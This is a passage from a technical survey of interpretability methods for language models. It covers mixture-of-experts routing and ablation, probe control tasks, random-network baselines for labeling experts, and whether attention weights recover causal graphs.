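Athmaram and colleagues think digits appeared in the text because each digit makes another more likely. When they forced the path only for the first four tokens, digits still made up 0.60 of the output. They suspect that a single religion word doesn't make another more likely in this way, but they didn't test that directly.

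Naming a path also requires testing its effect on other subjects. Of nine concepts, only religion and money had strong effects. The path for nature raised the probability of religion words but lowered that of nature words. Someone who compared it with a random path on religion words alone might have called it a religion path.

Finally, they removed experts that the model had chosen on its own. On 64 religion prompts, they compared removing one expert on the religion path, in one layer, with removing a matched expert off the path. Removing the expert on the path lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more, with a confidence interval from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less. With a control matched for output size, the difference was 0.09 points. Neither result is reliable evidence of a selective effect. The same test for clock times could hardly have detected a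 drop, because the model already gave the right kind of token a probability of 99.98%.

### Whether the router picks the best experts

A router might also choose experts that help less than others it could have used. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested this on the models' own solutions to hard mathematics problems, using only solutions that reached the correct answer. For each token, they drew 32 alternative sets of experts from the 32 experts with the highest router scores. Each set had as many experts as the router's own, so none used more computation. They then ran the model with each set and recorded the probability of the actual next token.

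They grouped the tokens by their average probability across the alternatives. Confident tokens averaged above 90%, ambiguous ones between 50% and 90%, and fragile ones at most 50%. These are the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's set ranked first of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability of the next token with the router's set | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
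| Probability with the best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

The router's set would rank first about 3% of the time by chance. It ranked first far more often on confident tokens, where the choice made almost no difference, but less often than chance on fragile tokens, where the choice mattered. Results for three other models were broadly similar, though OLMoE's router did about twice as well as chance on fragile tokens.

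The router's set is rarely the best, but that doesn't make it a bad one. The alternatives are random variations on the router's own ranking, so its set may tend to fall in the middle of them. On fragile tokens it was among the top ten 37% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. The researchers also picked the best set after seeing which token came next, information the router didn't have. The paper calls the router "uninformative" on fragile tokens, which fits the evidence better than "misrouted".

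Training allows this because experts that didn't run get no gradient from the main loss, even if their outputs would have been better. For a router that normalizes the weights of its chosen experts, let $C$ be the loss on a token, $h$ the layer's output, $E_j$ the output of expert $j$, $g_j$ its weight and $S$ the chosen set. The gradient for the expert's score $s_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\, \nabla_h C \cdot (E_j - h) & \text{if } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

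If moving the output toward $E_j$ would lower the loss, training raises that expert's score. Suppose the right answer were 0 in the example where A and B run and the output is 8.4. Training would raise B's score and lower A's, but it would not adjust C's score based on C's output of −2 until A's score fell below C's. Load balancing can make C run more often, but it depends on how heavily each expert is used, not on which expert would have helped with this token.

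Yoon and colleagues then retrained only the last layer's router to prefer the better sets, which changed less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. The updated models solved slightly more competition problems for most of the attempt limits tested. The experts hadn't changed, so some of the difficulty with hard tokens lies in the routing. A large gating weight on a hard token is therefore poor evidence that the expert was the most useful one available.

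### Why forcing can work where removal does nothing

Forcing the router to select an expert tests whether that expert is sufficient to push the output in some direction, while removing the expert tests whether it is necessary. If two experts both raise the probability of religion words, forcing the router to select either one can raise it further, but removing one may change little because the other still runs.

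The forcing experiments were also much stronger than the removal experiment. Athmaram and colleagues forced the model to use particular experts in 16 or 32 layers at once and gave them nearly all the weight, but they removed only one expert from one layer. Removing the whole path would be a fairer comparison, but they leave that to future work. Removing a single expert can have selective effects in some models, as Ternovtsii and Bilak found with cosine routing. For now, the religion result supports the claim that these experts *can* promote religion words, but not that the model relies on them when it writes about religion.

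Removal may also have little effect because other parts of the model compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that removing one attention layer from a language model increased another's effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for this apparent repair, one that doesn't require the model to detect damage. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score for "true", and a later neuron responds to that signal by subtracting 3, for a net effect of 2. If researchers remove the component, the neuron receives no signal and subtracts nothing. Its contribution rises from −3 to 0, which looks like a repair, but the neuron is following the same rule as before.

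In this example, removing the component lowers the score by only 2. That correctly measures what the model loses without the component, but it understates the 5 that the component itself adds. Anyone making a claim about an expert should specify which of these two quantities they mean.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this by changing the first signal in steps. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the signal. These components were neurons and parts of attention heads in ordinary models, so the result may not carry over to experts. Mixture-of-experts models can also compensate through routing, because removing an expert changes the hidden state and routers in later layers may then pick different experts. Researchers can separate this rerouting from the direct effect by repeating the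 removal while keeping the later routers' original choices.

### States the model never reaches by itself

Setting a component to zero isn't always neutral. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones. The neutral value is 5, and setting the neuron to zero pushes it well below its value for false statements. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the usual ways of removing a component therefore change it by different and uncontrolled amounts. Replacing a component with its average value is often closer to neutral, but the average can still be wrong for a particular input.

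Combining parts of two normal states can also produce an abnormal one. Suppose a model's normal states all lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common interventions produce such states. They call the change harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

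A pernicious change can give the answer the researchers hoped for. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted mechanisms in four language models. These mechanisms stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but many interventions succeeded only because they activated one. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance from the altered state to its nearest normal neighbor was worse than guessing at identifying these cases.

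Such cases seem to be rare in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on abnormal activity in individual neurons. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions depended on it, using a method that had to avoid the directions where the real mechanism probably lay. Checking for abnormal activity in individual neurons can miss mechanisms in which every neuron stays within its normal range, so the true rates could be higher.

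Path steering carries a similar risk. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an expert that ranks first without steering has a weight of about 0.42, but the constant that steering adds raised the forced expert's weight to about 0.96. In OLMoE, whose weights don't normally sum to one, the constant also raised the chosen experts' total weight from about 0.4 to 0.98, and steering along the clock-time path had no effect on digits. When Athmaram and colleagues restored the normal total, digits rose from 4% to 28% of the output, so an unnatural total can hide an effect as well as create one. However, only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

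They also forced the model to use the religion experts at more ordinary weights. At a nominal weight of 0.42, the probability of religion words was 3.45 times normal, but at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. On a second list of religion words, not used to build the path, the probability at 0.42 was 2.91 times normal, but the confidence interval ran from 0.76 to 5.52. The evidence that these experts make religion words more likely at the weights the model normally gives them is therefore much weaker than the sevenfold increase suggests.

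## Test the name given to an expert or attention head

An expert can affect a model's output and still have the wrong name. For example, the path built from nature words promoted religion words instead. Calling something "the medicine expert" therefore requires separate evidence that "medicine" describes the expert better than other names would.

Researchers had already made this kind of inference with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's hidden states. When a probe succeeds, people tend to conclude that the model represents the property and uses it. People who name experts often reason the same way, concluding that one expert must be for medicine because the router's choices predict which texts are medical. The main criticisms of probes therefore apply to experts too.

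### Control tasks

A probe can be accurate because it has memorized the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They trained probes to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word, using hidden states from the language model ELMo. They then gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same probes on those tags. Knowing grammar doesn't help with random tags, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones:

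| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network was the most accurate by a tenth of a point, but it also learned nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Which layer looked better also depended on the measure. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%, against 96.6% on the second) but more selective on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first).

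Researchers can apply this test to an expert labeled "medicine" by drawing a random list of words as common as the medical ones and searching the same experts for the best match. Suppose the medicine expert runs on 48% of the medical words, and the best match for the random list runs on 31% of its words. Only the extra 17 points support the label, because the search and routing by token identity could explain the other 31.

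*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give each word one fixed label, so "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, although it can be either in English. The best strategy is then pure memorization, which makes the control unlike real language. A random word list has the same flaw, because "culture" would either always count as medical or never, so it doesn't replace comparing the same token across subjects.

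Selectivity was misleading in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). The paper's probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a model's representations can't help with a random task, so the probe isn't always the cause of low selectivity.

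A control can also test a specific alternative explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Hidden states from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes outscored their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

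Names for attention heads especially need a control for position. Suppose a head attends from objects to their verbs in 40% of sentences, and someone calls it the verb–object head. If the verb comes exactly two words before the object in 40% of sentences, a head that always attends two words back would get the same score. Checking how often the head attends to the verb when the verb is three or four words back would show whether the head is just attending to a fixed position.

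### Properties the model doesn't need

Even a selective probe may detect information that doesn't help the model with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on past-tense pairs, so that tense couldn't help, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense. With one type of model, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When that type of model started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

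Routers provide an even clearer example. Because a router is usually linear, Ye and colleagues could split each hidden state $h$ exactly into a part that the router responds to and a part that it ignores:

$$h = h_{\text{vis}} + h_{\text{blind}}, \qquad R\,h_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

A probe given only $h_{\text{blind}}$, the part of the hidden state that can't influence the layer's choice of expert, still predicted the first-choice expert about 67% of the time. So finding medical content in the hidden state with a probe doesn't show that the router uses it.

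To copy the past-tense experiment, researchers could train a small mixture-of-experts model without any medical text and then run some through it. If one expert still receives most of that text, such an expert can appear without any medical text in training.

It is cheaper to remove the property from a trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the responses to the criticism of probes, under the name of amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. Researchers delete the information about a property from the hidden state and check whether the model's behavior changes. For a router, suppose medical and other tokens differ along a direction $v$ of length 1. Replacing $h$ with $h-(v\cdot h)\,v$ removes that direction, and expert $i$'s score changes by

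$$\Delta s_i = -(r_i\cdot v)(v\cdot h)$$

where $r_i$ is the expert's row in the router's matrix. If $r_{12}\cdot v$ is 0.5 and $v\cdot h$ is 4, expert 12's score falls by 2. If every other score also falls by 2, the routing stays the same, and the medical direction didn't decide it. A good control is to remove a direction for an unrelated property that changes the hidden state by as much. Researchers should also train a new probe afterwards, because one direction rarely holds everything about a subject.

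### Convincing labels on random networks

A method for naming components should do worse on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features, which are patterns from a large learned collection. A language model then describes each feature from texts where it is active, and the score measures how well the description picks out other texts where the feature is active.

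In the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, scores for the trained model overlapped with scores for copies with random parameters. Scores fell to near chance only when each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. In smaller models, the random copies scored lower than the trained model.

The descriptions of the random networks' features may have been accurate. Those features tended to respond to one or a few tokens, which a description like "active on the word 'the'" can capture correctly. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A high score therefore shows that a name predicts when a component is active, but the component may be doing something trivial.

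*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. In the paper's own experiment, probes read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT much better than chance, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for 100 copies of BERT with random parameters. For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable from those of the random copies. Random parameters still give each word its own vector, which may be enough for a probe to recognize a word like "awful".

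The paper turns the comparison into a significance test. If $B$ random networks go through the same analysis and $m$ of them score at least as high as the trained one, then

$$p = \frac{1+m}{B+1}$$

If 7 of 100 random networks match a label's score, $p$ is $8/101$, or about 0.08. If none match it, 20 random networks are enough to bring $p$ below 0.05.

For experts, randomizing only the router tests whether the names reflect what it learned. A random router applied to trained hidden states will still group similar tokens, so its experts may get sensible names too. If those names score as well as the real experts' names, the real names describe the hidden states more than anything the router learned. Randomizing the whole network tests whether the names depend on training at all.

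### What experts do

Early reports disagreed about whether experts specialize in domains. The OLMoE paper reported that some do, unlike the Mixtral paper. *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) applies OLMoE's measure, the share of a domain's tokens for which an expert runs, to DeepSeekMoE. That model runs 6 of 64 experts per token, so the paper compares each share with 9.4%, the rate under equal use. Only a few experts stood out in any domain.

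That baseline can make a busy expert look specialized. An expert that runs on 20% of all tokens will be at twice the baseline in an average domain without preferring any. Dividing by the expert's own overall use solves the problem, and by Bayes' rule it gives the ratio that *RouterInterp* used to repeat Mixtral's count:

$$\frac{P(\text{expert}\mid\text{domain})}{P(\text{expert})}=\frac{P(\text{domain}\mid\text{expert})}{P(\text{domain})}$$

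*RouterInterp* argues that text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many topics, and that these are mostly unrelated. To test this, the researchers found the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when each expert ran, and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert handled one domain, all 20 of its features should fall in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. The averages were 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, roughly a third of the way from chance to a single domain.

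Expecting an expert's features to fall into one cluster is very strict, since a real medicine expert might have separate clusters for drugs and injuries. On the other hand, the 16.6 figure is based on clusters of equal size. If the sizes were unequal, random features would fall into fewer clusters, so the experts may be closer to chance than they look. Shuffling the features among the experts would give a better baseline.

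The researchers also had a language model write a description of each expert from up to 45 features. One expert's description covers bruises and other injuries, programming and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Another language model used the descriptions to predict whether an expert had run on the marked tokens in a passage. The descriptions had average F1 scores of 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of each expert's most frequent tokens. Descriptions written from whole passages instead of features scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, so some of the gain doesn't depend on the features. In one version that scored about 0.49, the expert had run in only 47% of the passages that matched its description.

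Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They describe experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or completing the names of Iranian provinces and districts. For each expert, they gave a language model the 20 passages where the expert's weighted output was largest, along with the words the expert promoted most, and the model wrote a one-sentence label. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8.

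Herbst and colleagues also tested the labels on new sentences. For 30 OLMoE experts, they wrote sentences with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that it should promote, such as "the" and "room" in "the elephant in the room". In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the target word or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any expert that runs and contributes positively is in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the expert didn't run in 80% of cases. With equal use, it would be idle 87.5% of the time, so this doesn't show that it runs less often on unrelated text. Experts did run much more consistently on their own sentences, which is useful evidence for the labels. The test measures each expert's direct contribution without removing any expert, although Herbst and colleagues call it causal.

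Their evidence that the neurons inside experts are unusually specialized has a different problem. For each of 58 concepts, they kept the best probe from any layer and any expert. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, and if each expert received an eighth of the 5,000 available tokens, its test set would contain only about 156. If every probe were really right 85% of the time and the researchers picked the best one by test score, luck alone would raise the winning score to about 94%. In an ordinary model with 32 layers and 1,250 test tokens per layer, luck would raise it only to about 87%.

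Ye and colleagues accept that single experts mix meanings but argue that paths through the layers don't. Besides the path for "overseas", they found one taken by "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat). But with 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths for the 10 million tokens they analyzed. Such a fine division could produce small, coherent groups even if the router were not especially sensitive to meaning.

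They partly addressed this by clustering tokens in three ways, using only the part of the hidden state that affects routing, only the part that doesn't, or all of it. At least 95% of the clusters were interpretable in every case, but those based on the routing part were more varied. Ten tokens sampled from a cluster included 4.3 distinct ones on average with the routing part, 1.1 with the other part and 1.4 with the whole hidden state. So the routing part does group different words by meaning. But they didn't score single experts in the same way, so it's unclear how much clearer paths are than single experts. Paths also aren't always about meaning. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, some paths mostly handled punctuation, people's names or verbs such as "said", both with ordinary routing and with the paper's own method.

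### How much of the disagreement is about measurement

*RouterInterp* also ran Herbst and colleagues' labeling method under its own test, where the method's score on OLMoE fell to 0.31. The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Herbst and colleagues | *RouterInterp* |
|---|---|---|
| Passages where the expert ran | 10, with its strongest outputs | 15, including ordinary ones |
| Passages where it didn't run | 10 | 85 |
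| What counts as a match | A rough fit | A specific fit in context |
| F1 from always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The proportion of negative passages alone can make a large difference to a label's F1 score. Suppose a label matches 80% of the passages where an expert ran and 20% of those where it didn't. With 10 passages of each kind, it gets 8 hits, 2 misses and 2 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.80. With 15 passages where the expert ran and 85 where it didn't, it gets 12 hits, 3 misses and 17 false alarms, and the score drops to 0.55 even though the label's match rates are the same.

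The rest of the drop probably comes from the choice of passages and the stricter matching. An expert's strongest outputs may all come from LaTeX brackets while most of its tokens come from elsewhere, just as the top of Shazeer and colleagues' lists contained only the most extreme inputs. Under *RouterInterp*'s test, 19% of the labels for OLMoE scored exactly zero because they were too narrow. An expert can therefore have its largest effect when it closes LaTeX brackets and still handle many unrelated things.

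Differences in how broad the names are explain more of the dispute. "Medicine" is too broad for most experts and "cholesterol" too narrow, and a study that looks only for subjects will miss an expert that closes brackets in every subject. As further evidence, Herbst and colleagues report that experts in OLMoE's late layers look more specialized when the vocabulary is sorted into 5,000 groups instead of 10. But merging groups can't raise their measure of specialization, so finer groups will nearly always give a higher score, and the large size of the increase is better evidence than the increase itself.

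The studies also measure different things, since *RouterInterp* predicts which tokens an expert receives, while Herbst and colleagues look mainly at what the expert outputs. An expert that receives tokens about bruises and diodes might apply one operation to both or a separate operation to each, and *RouterInterp* doesn't establish which. Even allowing for these differences, the studies disagree about whether an expert's ordinary inputs have one theme. *RouterInterp* has stronger evidence on this question because it tested ordinary passages and penalized false alarms more heavily. However, it covers only two models, and Herbst and colleagues found higher scores in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts, so larger and sparser models may be easier to label.

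### What to report with a label

A reader can judge a label from four results. These are invented figures for an expert that someone wants to call the medicine expert:

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on new texts | The expert runs on 480 of 1,000 medical tokens (48%) |
| False positives | It also runs on 1,900 of 19,000 other tokens (10%) |
| Random-expert baseline | Experts with the same overall use run on 12% of medical tokens on average |
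| Number of experts searched | 1,536, and the best one for a random word list runs on 31% of the words on it |

The new texts should come from documents that nobody used to choose the expert or its name, and preferably from other sources. The baseline experts should be used about as often as the labeled one, because a rarely used expert would make the comparison too easy. Testing 1,536 experts at the usual 5% level would produce about 77 "medicine experts" by chance. To correct for this, researchers can repeatedly shuffle the medical labels among whole documents, rerun the entire search, and record the best score from each run. The formula for random networks then gives the p-value.

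Only 20% of the tokens this expert receives are medical, so calling it "the medicine expert" would mislead most readers. An accurate label would be "runs about four times as often on medical text as on text in general."

Rival names should go through the same tests. If "words with Greek or Latin roots" predicts the expert's tokens as well as "medicine" does, testing the expert on legal texts full of Latin terms could help decide between them.

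## Ask when attention recovers a causal graph

Under some conditions, attention weights provably match the causal graph that generated the data. A causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes, or parents. A biologist who takes attention between genes as evidence of regulation is treating the weights as an estimate of such a graph, so it matters which conditions the proofs require.

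### A task that requires the graph

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) introduces a task that a model can't do well without knowing the causal graph. The graph connects positions in a sequence and is the same for every sequence. Each position has at most one parent, which comes earlier. For example, position 5 might always depend on position 3.

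Each sequence gets a new random transition table, which gives the probability of each token for each possible parent token. Positions without a parent get independent random tokens, and the table determines the probabilities for the rest. The final token is random, and the model has to predict what the table would produce from it.

If the final token is "b", a good strategy is to find every position whose parent is "b" and average the tokens there. A Transformer can do this with two attention layers. In the first, each position attends to its parent and copies the parent's token. In the second, the last position attends to all positions whose copied token matches the final token.

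Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds this solution in a simplified model where first-layer attention depends only on position. They fixed most of the parameters and trained one matrix per layer, starting with the first layer, using the exact average loss instead of a finite sample. They also assumed that no transition is too rare, that parents influence their children, and that the random tables favor no particular token. If the sequences are long enough, every position that has a parent ends up giving that parent nearly all its attention weight, with a shortfall of order $1/T$, where $T$ is the sequence length. In their experiments, the first layer still converged to the graph when they trained all the parameters of a two-layer attention model together.

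### Why the parent gets the weight

The proof depends on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Training starts with equal attention to all earlier positions. The gradient then pushes up the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ according to

$$g_{i,j}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(s_i\mid s_j)}{\mu_\pi(s_i)}\right]-1$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the tokens at the two positions, $\pi(s_i\mid s_j)$ is the table's probability of $s_i$ after a parent $s_j$, and $\mu_\pi(s_i)$ is the overall frequency of $s_i$. The average $\mathbb{E}$, taken over all tables and sequences, is large if the tokens at $j$ and $i$ tend to form pairs that the table favors. When $j$ is the parent of $i$, $g_{i,j}$ equals the chi-squared mutual information between the two positions, a variant of standard mutual information. For any other $j$, $g_{i,j}$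 is at most the average of the parent's chi-squared mutual information with $i$ and $j$'s chi-squared mutual information with $i$.

The last step of the argument uses the data processing inequality, by which information can't increase as it passes along a chain. If position $i$ depends on earlier positions only through its parent, no other earlier position can share more information with $i$ than the parent does. Under the proof's assumptions, the parent shares strictly more, so its score grows fastest.

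If a position has no parent, $g_{i,j}$ is zero everywhere and attention stays evenly spread. Even a perfectly trained model therefore gives weight to positions that have no influence on it.

### A chain of three bits

Suppose X is a fair random bit, Y copies X but flips it with probability 0.1, and Z copies Y in the same way. X and Y share $1-H(0.1)\approx 0.53$ bits, where $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. X and Z agree when both steps keep the bit or both flip it, which happens 82% of the time, so they share only $1-H(0.18)\approx 0.32$ bits. For this fixed flip rate, $g$ is 0.64 for Z's parent, Y, and 0.51 for X, so Z's attention moves toward Y.

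Mutual information doesn't determine the direction of the arrows, though. Y shares 0.53 bits with each neighbor, and a chain from Z to Y to X would have the same probabilities. If the sequence listed the variables in the order Z, Y, X, then X would learn to attend to Y. Nichani and colleagues' model gets the arrows right because every parent comes before its child and the mask hides later positions.

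Now suppose an unrecorded bit, C, causes both A and B, each of which copies it with a 0.1 chance of flipping. A and B agree 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits. If A comes before B and no other recorded token is related to B, a model can predict B better by attending to A, but forcing A to be 1 wouldn't change B. The false edge from A to B can look stronger than a true one, since a real parent with a flip rate of 0.2 shares only 0.28 bits with its child. The theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the sequence includes every parent.

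### More than one parent

Nichani and colleagues trained models on graphs with two or three parents per position, and each attention head learned a different parent, but they left the proof to future work. But in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) show that all the heads learned the same parent when every head was rewarded for attending to positions with high mutual information.

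Their solution gives each head its own measure, based on how a child depends on one particular parent. They proved that, with a suitable version of this measure, each head finds its parent. The method requires the number of parents and good estimates of the measures. Training then maximizes the sum of these estimates, each multiplied by its attention weight, so each head moves its weight to the position with the highest estimate. Most of the causal discovery therefore happens before the attention layer starts to learn. Ordinary next-word training doesn't use this objective, so the proof gives little reason to expect a language model's heads to find separate parents.

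### Attention as a structural equation model

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, make a bolder proposal, which applies to models that nobody trained on a special task. They compare attention with a linear structural equation model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise:

$$X = GX+\Lambda U \quad\Rightarrow\quad X=(I-G)^{-1}\Lambda U$$

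The matrix $G$ contains the direct effects, $U$ is the noise, and $(I-G)^{-1}$ sums the effects along every path through the graph. An attention layer outputs $Z=AV$, where $A$ contains the attention weights and $V$ the values. Rohekar and colleagues match $A$ with $(I-G)^{-1}\Lambda$ and $V$ with $U$. On this interpretation, an attention weight measures a total effect, so a large weight may not indicate a direct edge.

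To find the edges, they use $AA^\top$ from the last layer as the tokens' covariance matrix and calculate partial correlations, which measure how two variables are related when others are held fixed. In the chain of bits, neighbors have a correlation of 0.8 and the ends 0.64, so

$$\rho_{XZ\cdot Y}=\frac{0.64-0.8\times 0.8}{\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.8^2)}}=0$$

X and Z are unrelated once Y is fixed, so the method draws no edge between them. A and B have no recorded variable to hold fixed, so their edge remains. But the algorithm can mark the ends of an edge as undetermined, which allows for a hidden common cause. This is clearly better than treating each large weight as a cause.

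The step from attention to covariance is doubtful, however. The formula $AA^\top$ is correct only if the values at different positions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Rohekar and colleagues justify this assumption with the central limit theorem, but by the last layer each position's vector already contains information from the others. If two tokens attend only to themselves and their values have a correlation of 0.64, their outputs do too, but $AA^\top$ gives a correlation of zero. Softmax weights are always positive, so without a mask $AA^\top$ also gives every pair of tokens a positive correlation, even if they are independent or negatively related.

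For any invertible covariance matrix and any order of the variables, some linear structural equation model reproduces the matrix, so finding a model with the same covariance doesn't help show that attention has recovered the causal graph either.

The biggest question is what the graph describes. These correlations come from the model's vectors for a single sequence, not from repeated observations of the world. Rohekar and colleagues connect the two by assuming that a causal graph generated each training sequence and that each output vector uniquely represents its input token. It's hard to say what that graph would be for a film review, or how "bad" could cause "but". They acknowledge that the graph may have no causal meaning, in which case they claim only that it shows which tokens are conditionally independent.

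Their experiments also test explanations of the model and never compare a recovered graph with a known one. On film reviews, they looked for a small set of words that changes BERT's prediction when masked. For reviews of 60 tokens, their sets averaged 3.5 words, compared with 13.1 and 6.4 for two methods that use attention weights directly. This is decent evidence that the graph helps locate words the model relies on. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, a follow-up on board games, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) found that a GPT model tended to make legal moves when its attention encoded a causal structure with high confidence. This connects the structure to the model's performance but doesn't show that the edges are correct.

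### Predicting is not intervening

Time series seem better suited to causal claims, because causes come before effects. Most methods here build on Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the remaining data provide. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, define its absence as

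$$\mathbb{E}[\,y_t\mid \text{full history}\,]=\mathbb{E}[\,y_t\mid \text{history without } x\,]$$

where $x$ is the possible cause and $y_t$ is the next value of the series it might help predict. They warn against interpreting this kind of predictive relevance as the effect of a policy.

Suppose a central bank raises interest rates whenever its private forecasts point to inflation. In data without those forecasts, past rate rises would help predict higher inflation, so interest rates would Granger-cause inflation. A rate rise could still leave inflation lower than it would otherwise have been. Attending strongly to interest rates would improve a model's forecasts, but someone who used its attention weights to set policy might get even the direction of the effect wrong.

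### Gradients instead of attention

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, give conditions under which prediction does reveal the graph. The recorded window must include every parent, causes must take at least one time step to act, and no effects may cancel exactly. Hidden influences are allowed only if they create no extra dependence between a series and its non-parents once the parents are known. Then series $j$ is a parent of series $i$ at lag $\ell$ exactly when

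$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(X_{i,t}\mid X_{<t})}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}}\right)^{2}\right]>0$$

A small change to the parent's past value must change the predicted distribution. With Gaussian noise of constant size, the squared gradient of the ordinary forecast is enough.

The theorem holds for any model that fits the distribution well, whether or not it uses attention. Wang and colleagues also tried recovering the graph from attention weights. The weights gave a fairly accurate graph in a one-layer Transformer, but revealed little about the structure in a four-layer one, where information mixes between positions. Wang and colleagues therefore use a gradient-based score that follows all the routes through the network.

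Their method did well in simulations with long lags and nonlinear effects, given enough data. It produced more false links as they added hidden variables. Applying a second algorithm, designed to handle hidden causes, to the Transformer's graph removed much of this error.

They also changed inputs by one standard deviation and found that the effects on the forecasts closely matched the gradients. This test intervenes only on the model. The forecaster would predict higher inflation if someone raised the interest rate in its input, because rate rises came before inflation in its training data.

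### Attention built for the purpose

Other researchers change the attention mechanism so that it contains an explicit graph. Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026), in *Mask2Cause*, turn each series' history into one token and add a learned gate, $\hat A_{ij}$, to the usual score:

$$\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}+\log(\hat A_{ij}+\delta)$$

The small constant $\delta$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A gate of 0.01 multiplies the source's term in the softmax by about 0.01, while a gate of 1 leaves it almost unchanged. All layers and heads share the gates, and a penalty pushes unnecessary ones toward zero. Unlike attention weights, the gates needn't sum to one, so a series can have several parents or none, and attention can always go to the series' own history. Accuracy fell considerably when Muhammad and colleagues gave each layer separate gates and averaged them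 afterwards.

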